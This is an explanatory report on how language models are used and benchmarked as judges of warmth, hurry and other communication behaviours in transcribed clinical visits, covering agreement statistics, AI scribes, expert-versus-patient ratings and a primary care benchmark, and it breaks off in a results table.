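# Responsible benchmarking of language models that judge clinical communication

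## How language models come to judge conversations between providers and patients

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rate how a provider (a doctor, nurse, therapist or other health professional) talks with a patient. A model used this way is called a judge model. It receives a transcript of the visit and a question about it, such as whether the provider was warm, attentive, hurried or domineering, and returns a label. To find out how far to trust a judge model, researchers test it on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of conversations that people have already rated and a rule for scoring how well the model's labels match theirs. The human rating treated as correct is called the reference label.

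### Surveys, actors and observers

Medical schools and health systems measure communication because they expect it to affect care. *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that ties good communication to trust, satisfaction and patients following their treatment, and through that to health. In a visit, unlike in ordinary conversation, the provider holds most of the power and the patient may be frightened, so a curt reply can be enough to keep the patient from bringing up a symptom.

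The cheapest way to measure communication is to ask patients. American hospitals send discharged patients a standard questionnaire with items such as how often doctors listened carefully, and the federal government publishes the results. Patients took part in the conversations, so their answers have an authority that no observer's do. But the questionnaire arrives days or weeks later, many patients never return it, and a single rating for a whole hospital stay cannot show a doctor which remark went wrong.

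Medical schools use simulated patients, who are people, often actors, who learn a case and play it the same way for every student so that the marks are comparable. The examiner or the actor then fills in a checklist. But the marks measure how a student behaves in an exam, which may have little to do with how the same student behaves in a clinic that is running late.

Trained observers avoid this problem by working from recordings of real visits. Many of them use the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS), a coding scheme that Bedmutha and colleagues call the gold standard for analysing medical conversation. RIAS coders sort each utterance into a category, such as a question or a reassurance. They also give global affect ratings, which record their overall impression of how people came across. Judge models mostly try to reproduce these global ratings.

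The global affect ratings cover twelve behaviours, which researchers in this field call social signals. The coder rates both the provider and the patient on dominance, attentiveness, warmth, engagement, empathy, respect and interactivity, from 1 (low) to 6 (high), with neutral at 3.5. Hurriedness is rated the same way, but only for the provider. The other four behaviours are unpleasant states, for which a 1 means that the coder saw no sign of the state. Irritation and nervousness are rated for both people, and sadness and emotional distress only for the patient. Counting the provider and patient separately, there are 21 ratings. The neutral point has no outside definition, so coders rate behaviour against their own sense of what is average. For example, a 5 for the provider's dominance means that the provider was more dominant than this coder expects a provider to be.

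Coders cut each visit into slices of about three minutes and rate each slice separately, which lets them pick up a warm greeting followed by a rushed goodbye. In the primary care recordings that Bedmutha and colleagues used, slices averaged 338 words and the last slice of a visit averaged only 201, so a rating of how a provider ended the appointment can be based on less than a page of text.

All this takes trained people, a lot of checking, and hours of listening. Most providers will never have a RIAS coder listen to any of their visits.

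### AI note-taking supplies the transcripts

Software that writes doctors' notes has made it cheaper to judge their conversations with patients. An AI scribe, also known as ambient voice technology, records the visit and drafts the entry for the medical record. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes using one in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She asks the patient's permission, sets her phone on the desk and starts the app, which tells her voice from the patient's. After the visit, the service transcribes the recording and a language model turns the transcript into a note. By the time the doctor signs the note, a transcript with speaker labels has already existed somewhere. A judge model needs such a transcript, so rating the provider takes only one more prompt.

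Estimates of AI scribe use depend on the survey and what it counts. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of US physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure, 81%, counts any use or awareness of AI.) A poll at about the same time by Doximity, a networking company for physicians, put use of scribes and similar listening tools at 29%, up from 20% in spring 2025.

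Figures for hospitals look much more impressive. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest records system, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. That count includes every hospital whose parent organisation had begun to install one. Even where a scribe is available, clinicians may use it for only a minority of visits. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, the tool had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes.

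British surveys give very different estimates of how many general practitioners use AI scribes. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners used one in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, put the share at 14%. A month or two of growth cannot explain the gap. Both teams recruited online, and Derksen and colleagues, who paid respondents through a market research company, had a sample that was younger and more male than the profession. But reweighting by sex and role raised their figure only to 43%, so the gap probably comes from who joins which panel, and the true share may lie anywhere between the two surveys' estimates.

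Scribes have spread well beyond these two countries. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one Spanish hospital network's system after 2.3 million uses. *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology* (Jary, 2026) announced a scheme in October 2026 to help England's National Health Service adopt scribes. The national surveys date from early 2026 or before, and the American ones show use rising, so the share of US physicians with a scribe is probably above three in ten as of December 2026.

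### From the microphone to the verdict

Bedmutha and colleagues built a pipeline to test three language models as judges of recorded primary care visits. Any judge of spoken conversation has to go through the same steps in some form, and an error in one step can ruin the results of later ones.

The process begins with an audio recording, made by a device such as a phone on a desk, which picks up words and tone but not faces. The people in the room know they are being recorded, and Bedmutha and colleagues suspect that this leads people to mask their usual behaviour, which would make irritation rarer in recordings than in other visits. Patients who refuse consent are missing from the recordings, although in *Ambient AI in primary care* the doctors who routinely asked for consent reported that a tenth of patients or fewer refused.

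Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. This removes tone, pace and loudness, so an "of course" said kindly looks the same as one said with irritation. The software also mishears words. Gordon warns that scribes confuse "I do" with "I do not", and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found similar trouble with medicines and diagnoses. A wrong drug name matters a great deal to the patient but has little effect on a rating of warmth. A lost negative matters to both, as when "I don't want to rush you" becomes "I want to rush you". The British doctors in *Ambient AI in primary care* met errors most often in consultations with several speakers (38%), with complicated histories (35%) and in languages other than English (31%). Those errors were in finished notes, so they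 include both misheard words and bad summaries, while a judge model that works from the transcript is affected only by the misheard words.

Next, separate software works out who spoke when. Suppose a patient brings her daughter, and the daughter snaps, "She's already told you that." If the software attributes the line to the doctor, the transcript makes the doctor seem irritable, and no judge model, however good, can tell from the text who really said it. Before testing, Bedmutha and colleagues removed slices with very few words or obvious transcription errors, which left 508 of 512. That kind of filter catches garbled text but misses a fluent sentence attributed to the wrong speaker.

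The prompt comes next. In this pipeline, it told the model to act as a behaviour analyst, described how the human coders had worked, explained the scoring and set the format of the answer. Some versions added rated examples or asked for reasons. The model had to be asked about each signal separately for every slice. The prompt's wording matters. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of text-based counselling in which Li and colleagues found that detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation between models' ratings and human ones by 23.61%. Two hospitals that buy the same model but write different prompts can therefore get different ratings for the same conversation.

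The model then returns its label, in this case a yes or a no. Bedmutha and colleagues had too few ratings at the ends of the six-point scale to use all of it, so they split it in two. A rating became a yes if it was above 3.5 for warmth and the other signals with a neutral midpoint, or above 1 for irritation and the other unpleasant states. The split makes scoring easier but hides how strong a signal was, so a provider who showed the coder a trace of irritation gets the same reference label as one who shouted.

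Finally, the label goes to someone, perhaps the provider, a teacher or a manager. Gordon explains that most scribe systems delete the recording after a set period, so a provider who disputes the label may have nothing to replay. Eileen Kim, an internist at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that overburdened doctors lack the time to review their scribes' notes properly, and that other AI tools then read the uncorrected notes and pass the errors on. A judge model that works from unchecked transcripts would pass on errors in much the same way.

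### Judging a provider, judging a model, talking to a patient

Much of the literature goes under the misleading name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Genovese and colleagues define it as using language models to evaluate the output of other AI systems, but they include the counselling study, in which the models rated people. It helps to distinguish three tasks.

That counselling study is an example of a model judging a human provider. Li and colleagues had four models rate the working alliance in 859 online sessions between 9 counsellors and 82 clients. The working alliance is how far counsellor and client agree on goals, work together and like each other. The researchers compared the models' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of human raters. Because the sessions were typed, there was no risk of mishearing audio or confusing the speakers.

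In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, Diekmann and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, with no provider involved. Four models answered 270 questions from patients, and five models graded the 1,080 answers, with three experts' labels as the standard. The graders matched the experts almost perfectly on grammar (mean accuracy 0.990) and on agreement with scientific consensus (0.976). Their accuracy on empathy was 0.486, the lowest of the eight measures.

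A model can also talk to patients itself. For example, Google's AMIE is an experimental system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. A human usually assesses such a model's manner with patients.

From here on, this report discusses models that judge human providers. Results from the other two tasks apply only partly. The weak empathy scores are a warning, because those graders had the complete text of each answer, while a judge of spoken visits has only what the microphone and software captured. Good scores on grammar or medical fact are almost no evidence that a model can recognise a hurried doctor.

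### What people would do with the judgements

A benchmark makes judge models comparable. Human coders rate a set of conversations once, each model rates the same conversations, and a scoring rule turns each model's agreement with the coders into a number. Because the conversations stay fixed, a difference between two models' scores reflects the models and their prompts. The scores do not depend on how the judgements will be used, although the intended uses vary considerably.

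Private feedback has the lowest stakes because only the provider sees the labels. The provider remembers the visit and can ignore a label that is plainly wrong. Bedmutha and colleagues report that providers value such timely, personal feedback. In training, a supervisor also looks at the labels with the student, and in an examination, an examiner counts them towards a pass. These settings have some advantages, since simulated patients present the same case to every student and a school can keep the recording for an appeal.

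Staff appraisal is the harshest of these uses. An employer collects labels over months, compares colleagues, and may use the results to decide a contract or bonus, while the provider may never learn which three minutes lowered the average. Microsoft and Press Ganey, a company that runs patient surveys for hospitals, already have a joint product in this field. Little in the technology prevents a tool made for one use from being put to another. Bedmutha and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that its purpose is to help the doctor with feedback, but a manager could run the same prompt to appraise staff.

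## Who decides what the right judgement is

When a judge model labels a doctor hurried, no instrument can determine whether the label is right, so people can only compare it with someone else's judgement. *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a further study of the primary care recordings described earlier, states that a correct prediction is one that agrees with expert judgement rather than one that matches an objective fact. Whether a model's judgement counts as false therefore depends heavily on who supplied the reference label and how.

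### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Agreement means that two raters give the same label, whether or not it is right. In benchmarks, accuracy means agreement with the reference label, so a model that matches the coders on 80 of 100 slices has an accuracy of 80%. Validity means that the label correctly describes what it is meant to measure, which here is how the provider behaved towards the patient.

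Raters can agree and all be wrong. In the earlier example, a transcript attributes a daughter's irritable remark to the doctor. Suppose three coders and a judge model read that transcript and all mark the doctor as irritated. The coders agree perfectly and the model's accuracy against their labels is 100%, yet the doctor was never irritated. No calculation on those four labels would expose the mistake. Somebody would have to listen to the recording or ask the people who were in the room.

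Models make this harder to notice because they score so consistently. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 score 122 case summaries by medical students, five times each. The scores hardly changed between runs, with an intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of how closely repeated ratings of the same items match, of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But even with the best prompt, the model matched the experts' scores only 71% of the time, so it was making much the same mistakes on every run.

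Different models can share mistakes too. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three models from three companies rated signs of ADHD in simulated people and agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.90. The researchers warn that a shared bias could produce such agreement. They also compared the models' ratings with those of human experts on 20 of the accounts, and the match was close.

### How kappa discounts luck

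Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. If nearly every slice deserves a "no", they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic tested a model that checks another AI system's answers to surgical patients. Physicians and the model each classified 1,285 answers as correct or incorrect.

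| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| Model: incorrect | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

The physicians and the model agreed on 878 + 322 = 1,200 answers, or 93.4%. The physicians labelled 72.2% of the answers correct and the model labelled 71.1% correct. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have labelled the same answer correct 51.3% of the time (0.722 × 0.711) and incorrect another 8.0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 59.4%, and kappa is (0.934 − 0.594) ÷ (1 − 0.594), or 0.84.

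In an invented example of a rare behaviour, a coder and a model each mark irritation in 5 of 100 slices, but only one slice is the same. They still agree on 92 slices, because neither marks irritation in 91 of them. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.16. The raw agreement is almost as high as at the Mayo Clinic, even though the model missed four of the five slices the coder marked.

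For ratings on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared weights, a 4 against a 5 counts as one unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as sixteen. Other studies report a correlation, which measures only how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A judge who marks everybody one point too low still has a perfect correlation with the reference, whereas versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that measure absolute agreement count the missing point as disagreement. A kappa of 0.6 in one study and a correlation of 0.6 in another therefore do not show that the two models are equally good.

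### Three experts and 200 conversations

The fullest evidence on whether experts agree about empathy comes from non-clinical conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 text conversations in which one participant described a problem and the other tried to help. Fifty came from each of four collections, which each had their own framework, meaning a set of questions for raters and a scale for the answers.

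| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale | Mean kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short exchanges between paid online workers | 3 | 5 points | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 3 | 3 points | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | A stranger's written reply to a personal story | 9 | 7 points | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats about a problem at work | 6 | 5 points | 0.55 |

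Three communication specialists answered all 21 questions, rating that question's 50 conversations each time, for a total of 1,050 ratings per expert. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did the same. The researchers also had 2,844 ratings from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The models performed similarly, and the main results are for Gemini, whose prompt included three conversations that an expert had already scored.

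Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Between Gemini and the median of the three experts, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. Crowdworkers had a median kappa of 0.33 against the experts, and they gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. The experts' kappas had a correlation of 0.67 with Gemini's and 0.17 with the crowdworkers'.

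Gemini's 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the model narrowly won. The experts' figure compares one person with another, including their individual quirks. Gemini's compares it with the middle of three opinions, where much of that individual variation has cancelled out. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about its own results. On whether a reply endorsed the user's view, two experts agreed with each other at only 0.40, yet two models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. By a rough calculation, if three equally good experts agree pairwise at 0.58, a fourth of the same quality should score about 0.67 against their average. By that standard, Gemini was slightly worse than another expert would have been, though far better than the crowd.

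### Why raters agree about questions and disagree about understanding

The spread from 0.11 to 0.84 follows a pattern. Experts agreed well on whether the helper explored the other person's experiences (median kappa 0.76), gave practical advice (0.77) or encouraged the person to say more (0.69). On these questions Gemini scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.86. For all three, a rater can point to specific words in the text, such as a question.

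Experts agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29 in EPITOME) or used paraphrase to show understanding (0.43 in Lend an Ear). To answer these questions, a rater has to guess what the helper understood and how the other person would have taken the reply. Kumar and colleagues point out that intentions do not appear in a transcript, so questions about them also invite guesswork. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts judged this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as one that everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged elaboration, and the fourth thought it showed understanding.

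*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) found a similar pattern in psychotherapy transcripts. The aspects of empathy on which a model and human raters agreed least were therapists' emotional reactions (ICC 0.60) and reflections (0.66), and the humans also agreed least with each other on these two. The humans were students with some training in psychology, so the figures are weak evidence about clinicians.

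The pattern has an exception that matters for judging providers. The pairs of experts agreed moderately (0.35, 0.49 and 0.51) on whether the helper dismissed the other person's emotions, but Gemini reached only 0.17, its lowest score on any question. Of everything in the four frameworks, this question comes closest to what a hospital would most want a judge model to catch.

The way Kumar and colleagues ran their study also limits their results. The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another. They worked without the long calibration that communication researchers normally go through, which probably lowered their agreement, so Kumar and colleagues treat the measured agreement as a minimum. The conversations were written peer support between strangers, in English, and nobody had to diagnose a medical problem or keep to a ten-minute appointment. The models date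 from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

### Marking students and counsellors

Medical schools offer a setting closer to a clinic. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) used 12 encounters between third-year students and simulated patients, all based on the same story of chest pain. A physician typed out each recording and a second physician checked the text, which avoided speech recognition errors. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and one physician then completed two checklists. The first listed 55 pieces of medical history that the student should have obtained, and the second listed 19 elements of how the student presented the assessment and plan to the patient.

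Each model agreed with the physician at a kappa of 0.89 on the history list, but on the presentation list the kappa was 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini. The two models agreed with each other on presentation at 0.72, slightly more than either agreed with the physician, though with 12 encounters the difference could be chance. Because there was only one human rater, it is unknown whether a second physician would have agreed with the first any more than the models did. Only 3 of the 19 presentation elements dealt with communication and closing the visit. The rest covered the diagnosis and the plan, so even the lower kappas mostly measure agreement on medical content and barely reflect judgements of warmth or hurry.

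Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, did score communication separately. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, 92 fourth-year students each interviewed a talking virtual patient for up to 15 minutes about a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. A member of the teaching staff marked each interview, and so did the model DeepSeek-V3. Information gathering was worth 50 of the 100 points and had about 40 checklist items, while communication was worth the other 50 and had ten criteria, such as summarising, moving smoothly between topics and showing humane concern.

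Agreement between the model and the teachers (ICC) was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication. Part of the disagreement came from inconsistency among the teachers. Ten of them shared the marking without formal calibration, and some were stricter than others. After accounting for the model's score and the clinical case, differences between teachers explained 52% of the remaining variation in communication marks, compared with 23% for information gathering.

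The scores were also bunched near the top, with a median communication mark from teachers of 48 out of 50. When scores vary so little, small disagreements lower the ICC. The researchers estimate that correcting for this raises the ICC for total scores from 0.51 to about 0.72, so 0.29 probably understates how well the model would do with a more varied group of students. An ICC of 0.29 is still poor for use in an examination, and Gao and colleagues advise against using such scores that way.

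The online counselling study mentioned earlier, *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), involved real clients, but experts rated only 79 of its 859 sessions, and those 79 involved 4 counsellors and 8 clients. GPT-4 alone rated the other 780. The best set-up gave GPT-4 detailed guidelines and told it to find evidence before scoring. Its average correlation with the experts was 0.50, so its ratings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in theirs. The correlation varied only slightly, from 0.47 for the emotional bond to 0.54 for agreement on how to work together.

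The three experts agreed with each other moderately well, with ICCs between 0.65 and 0.76 on the three parts of the scale, so their ratings were a usable standard for judging the model. GLM-4, another of the models, is further evidence that a model can be consistent without agreeing closely with experts. Without guidelines, it reproduced its own ratings almost exactly (ICC above 0.99), but their correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.39.

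The Mayo Clinic judge looks far better than any of these communication judges. In its main test, it sorted an AI assistant's answers into four classes, according to whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant handled it properly. Its kappa against the physicians was 0.852. But this task differed in ways that help a model. The prompt set out the physicians' rules as a series of decisions and supplied approved medical guidance to check each answer against. Two physicians had labelled every answer and settled their differences, so the reference labels were carefully considered. When the model rejected answers that the physicians had accepted, half the time it did so because it found the answer incomplete or too vague. People can use the guidance to debate such a complaint, but there is no approved guidance on how warm a doctor sounded. A hospital that buys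 a communication judge because of a kappa like 0.852 is relying on evidence about a different task.

### Experts as the yardstick

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should first measure how well experts agree on a question, and then compare the model's performance with that level of agreement. If experts disagree about whether a provider "demonstrated understanding", the question is probably too vague, and a model's failure to match one expert's answer is weak evidence about the model's ability. A model that departs from an answer most experts share has probably made a mistake.

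They also argue that the usual alternative, taking the experts' median as the truth and reporting an F1 score, hides too much. An F1 score combines misses and false flags into one number, and calculating it from a seven-point scale requires choosing where "no" ends and "yes" begins. For one question, whether a reply would make a person feel accepted, the F1 score between an expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending only on where the researchers made the cut. Bedmutha and colleagues also split their six-point ratings in two, so the same caution applies to scores on that benchmark.

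This argument is sound as far as it goes, and a benchmark that reports a model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret unless it also reports how well the experts agree with each other. One weakness is that it is easy to match experts who agree poorly. In Kumar and colleagues' study, pairs of experts judging whether replies were easy to understand agreed at 0.11, 0.28 and 0.41. Gemini's agreement was 0.27, near the middle of those figures, so it did as well as an expert at a task the experts could not do consistently.

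Researchers can also raise agreement without getting closer to the truth. Li and colleagues wrote their guidelines in three rounds, in which four people rated sessions, discussed their differences and revised the text. Agreement between the raters (ICC) rose from 0.53 to 0.61 to 0.66. Clearer definitions surely account for some of the rise, but some may come from the four colleagues learning each other's habits, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

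The more serious worry is that experts may share a bias. People trained in the same tradition may all hear a blunt but kind doctor as cold, and a model that imitates them will then look accurate when it makes the same mistake. In the primary care recordings, the coders' labels were distributed differently for White and non-White patients, and agreement between coders could not show whether the visits or the coders' expectations differed. To detect a shared bias, researchers need a view from outside the group, most obviously the patient's.

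### When the patient disagrees

Patients and trained observers can judge the same consultation very differently. For *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues (2024) recorded 98 real consultations with Dutch trainee general practitioners and assessed how far doctor and patient made decisions together. On scales from 0 to 100, the average scores were 19.1 from trained observers, 56.9 from the doctors themselves and 73.3 from the patients. The observers agreed closely with each other (ICC 0.87), so careless rating does not explain the gap.

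Part of the 54-point gap comes from the questionnaires. Observers scored the doctor's effort on five specific steps, such as helping the patient to weigh the options, while patients said how far they agreed with statements such as "My doctor and I selected a treatment option together." A patient who leaves content with a sensible plan will probably agree, even if the doctor never mentioned an alternative, so the gap doesn't measure anyone's error. It does show that a benchmark with observers' labels and one with patients' labels would give opposite pictures of the same doctors, and a judge model could do well on only one of them.

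The gap seems smaller for empathy. In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) had 56 medical students in Geneva interview simulated patients in a practice exam. The simulated patient scored the student's empathy straight afterwards, and an experienced teacher scored it from the video. Their scores had a correlation of 0.44. The students' scores of their own empathy had no clear relation to either, so a provider who calls a label unfair may be misjudging their own empathy, though the label could still be wrong.

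The Geneva study also shows what observers respond to. The teacher's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the student's non-verbal behaviour and 0.56 with empathic words. For the simulated patients the figures were 0.40 and 0.27. Posture, head movements and tone of voice all mattered to both. A judge model that reads only a transcript receives none of them. (The same teacher scored empathy and helped to code the non-verbal behaviour, which may have inflated the higher figures.)

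Kumar and colleagues found something similar in the Perceived Empathy conversations, where the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six questions that allow the comparison, the crowd raters, whom the study treats as unreliable, agreed with these recipients better than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients both gave generous marks out of politeness. They may be right, but a kappa of 0.11 is close to no agreement, which leaves open what the experts were measuring if the recipients could not feel it.

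There are reasons to take the patient's side in such a dispute. *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students*, a systematic review, concludes that ratings by real or simulated patients can show whether a person experienced empathy, while observers record visible conduct. Patients' ratings are also associated with outcomes that matter in medicine. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who rated their doctor's empathy high had about six times the odds of a better score for enablement, roughly how able they felt to cope with their health, compared with patients who rated it low. This held for both telephone and face-to-face visits. However, the same patients filled in both scales, so those who tend to answer positively may have given high scores on both.

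Li and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that avoids this problem. GPT-4's ratings of the working alliance correlated at about 0.30 with clients' own reports of how they were doing. The ratings and the reports come from different sources, so clients filling in forms generously cannot explain the link. The correlation is modest, but it bears on validity in a way that more agreement between experts would not.

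*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of a training system at the University of Rochester, comes closest to a three-way comparison of patient, observer and model. The researchers used recordings from an earlier trial in which simulated patients talked with participants and then rated them. Four other professional simulated patients rated the same conversations from video. The researchers gave the transcripts to several models with the same instructions and chose GPT-5.4 as their judge. The ratings covered whether the participant empowered the patient, was explicit and showed empathy.

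They then compared each rater with the average of the others, which is fairer than comparing a model's agreement with an average to the agreement between two individuals. The model's ICC was 0.746. The simulated patients who had been in the conversation reached 0.633, and the four observers ranged from 0.596 to 0.780. On these figures, the model, which had only the text, agreed with the consensus about as well as a person with the video did, and better than the simulated patients did.

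The result looks better than it is, partly because Hasan and colleagues picked the model on the same data that they used to compare it with humans. Before comparing, they also rescaled every rater's scores to remove differences in strictness, a correction that is missing when a hospital acts on raw scores. The model was weakest on explicitness (correlation 0.43), which the researchers could not explain. This is odd, since plain speaking ought to be among the easiest things to see in a transcript. Newer models did not do better. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher overall correlation than GPT-5.4 (0.774 against 0.759), which may mean that the labels or the lack of audio and video now limit the scores more than the model does.

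The consensus also favours the observers, who supplied four of the five scores in the average that the model had to match. The person in the conversation supplied the other. If a simulated patient felt something that the observers missed, the patient would count as the less reliable rater, and a model that missed it too would look better by comparison.

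## From a benchmark score to a number of false judgements

A doctor who receives feedback from a judge model will want to know how many of its labels are wrong, but a benchmark score does not directly measure this. A model with the same score can be wrong about one flag in ten in one clinic and nine in ten in another, only because the behaviour it is meant to detect is rarer in the second.

### Misses and false flags

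A judge model that answers yes or no can make two kinds of false judgement. It makes a false flag when it reports a behaviour that was absent according to the reference label, and a miss when it fails to report one that was present. When it is right, the result is either a true flag or a correct clearance, where the model and the coder both answered no. Researchers count these four outcomes and calculate:

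sensitivity = true flags ÷ (true flags + misses)

specificity = correct clearances ÷ (correct clearances + false flags)

precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Sensitivity is the share of present cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of absent cases that it clears. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, which matters most to a provider who has just received a flag. Balanced accuracy gives the present and absent groups equal weight, however many cases are in each. A model that always gives the same answer or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

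In the invented example from the discussion of kappa, a coder and a model each marked irritation in 5 of 100 slices but agreed on only one:

| | Coder: irritated | Coder: not irritated |
|---|---|---|
| Model: irritated | 1 | 4 |
| Model: not irritated | 4 | 91 |

The model's sensitivity is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20, and its specificity is 91 ÷ 95, or 0.96. Its precision is also 0.20, and its balanced accuracy is 0.58. Its raw accuracy is 92%, but a model that never reported irritation would reach 95%.

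This problem occurs in real benchmarks. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares language models with physicians on triage decisions. In one set of results, every accuracy figure was below the 83.8% to 85.5% achievable by always giving the more common answer. The paper advises reading accuracy alongside balanced accuracy and kappa.

Balanced accuracy avoids the trap, but it ignores the base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is. Precision depends heavily on it:

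precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If half of all slices contain the behaviour, 90% of the model's flags are correct. If one slice in a hundred contains it, only 8% are correct, because false flags on the other 99 slices far outnumber the true ones.

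### What the primary care benchmark contains

The main evidence on judge models and real visits comes from the primary care recordings described earlier. Bedmutha and colleagues released their study as a preprint, *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, in May 2025 and published a revised version, *SocialLM*, in June 2026.

The recordings come from Establishing Focus, a randomised trial that ran between 2002 and 2006 and tested a short course for physicians on organising the time in a visit. The trial recorded 782 visits. Coders rated 91 of them, which involved 22 providers and yielded the 508 usable slices. The benchmark therefore covers the habits of few people, with about 23 slices per provider. All the providers had agreed to take part in a trial about better communication, and some had just had the training, which is probably one reason the coders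 saw so little bad behaviour.

*Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 91 visits and states that a trained observer rated each slice. Training in RIAS, the coding scheme, gives coders shared definitions, but these leave plenty of room for judgement. Irritation means showing displeasure or exasperation. The definition of dominance, "confidently aggressive and self-assured, but can be domineering at times", includes both praise and criticism, so a provider flagged for dominance cannot tell which one the label means.

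Both teams reduced the six-point ratings to yes or no because most ratings sat close to the average, so a model that predicts numbers could do well by guessing the average every time, regardless of the conversation. Chen and colleagues counted a slice as a yes if its rating was above the average for that signal, whereas Bedmutha and colleagues used the fixed cut-offs described earlier, such as 3.5 for warmth. If the average rating for warmth were 4.2, a slice rated 4 would be a no in Chen and colleagues' study and a yes in Bedmutha and colleagues' later one. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even though the conversations are the same.

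The number of signals these systems cover has grown quickly. An earlier system by members of the same team could model only four from features of the voice: dominance, interactivity, engagement and warmth. Chen and colleagues covered 17 from the text. They left out the provider's irritation, hurriedness and nervousness, and the patient's empathy, because fewer than 2% of slices were rated high on each. Every slice had the lowest possible rating for the provider's nervousness.

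Bedmutha and colleagues cover 20 of the 21 signals, presumably all except that one. They could bring back rare signals such as irritation because they asked about them in a prompt instead of training their models on rated slices. Prompting removes the need for training examples, but researchers still need examples of irritation to test whether the answers are right, and the recordings contain hardly any.

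### Slightly better than chance

Bedmutha and colleagues tested FLAN-T5-base, which has 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They tried four kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions with rated examples, instructions that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and instructions with both. Llama tended to perform best, but FLAN-T5 often beat Gemma, which is eight times its size. Adding examples or reasoning to the prompt made little difference.

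They also combined the answers from several models and prompts into an ensemble, and compared everything with BERT, a small, older language model that they trained on the rated slices. The average balanced accuracies were:

| | Preprint, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single combination of model and prompt | 0.588 | 0.588 |
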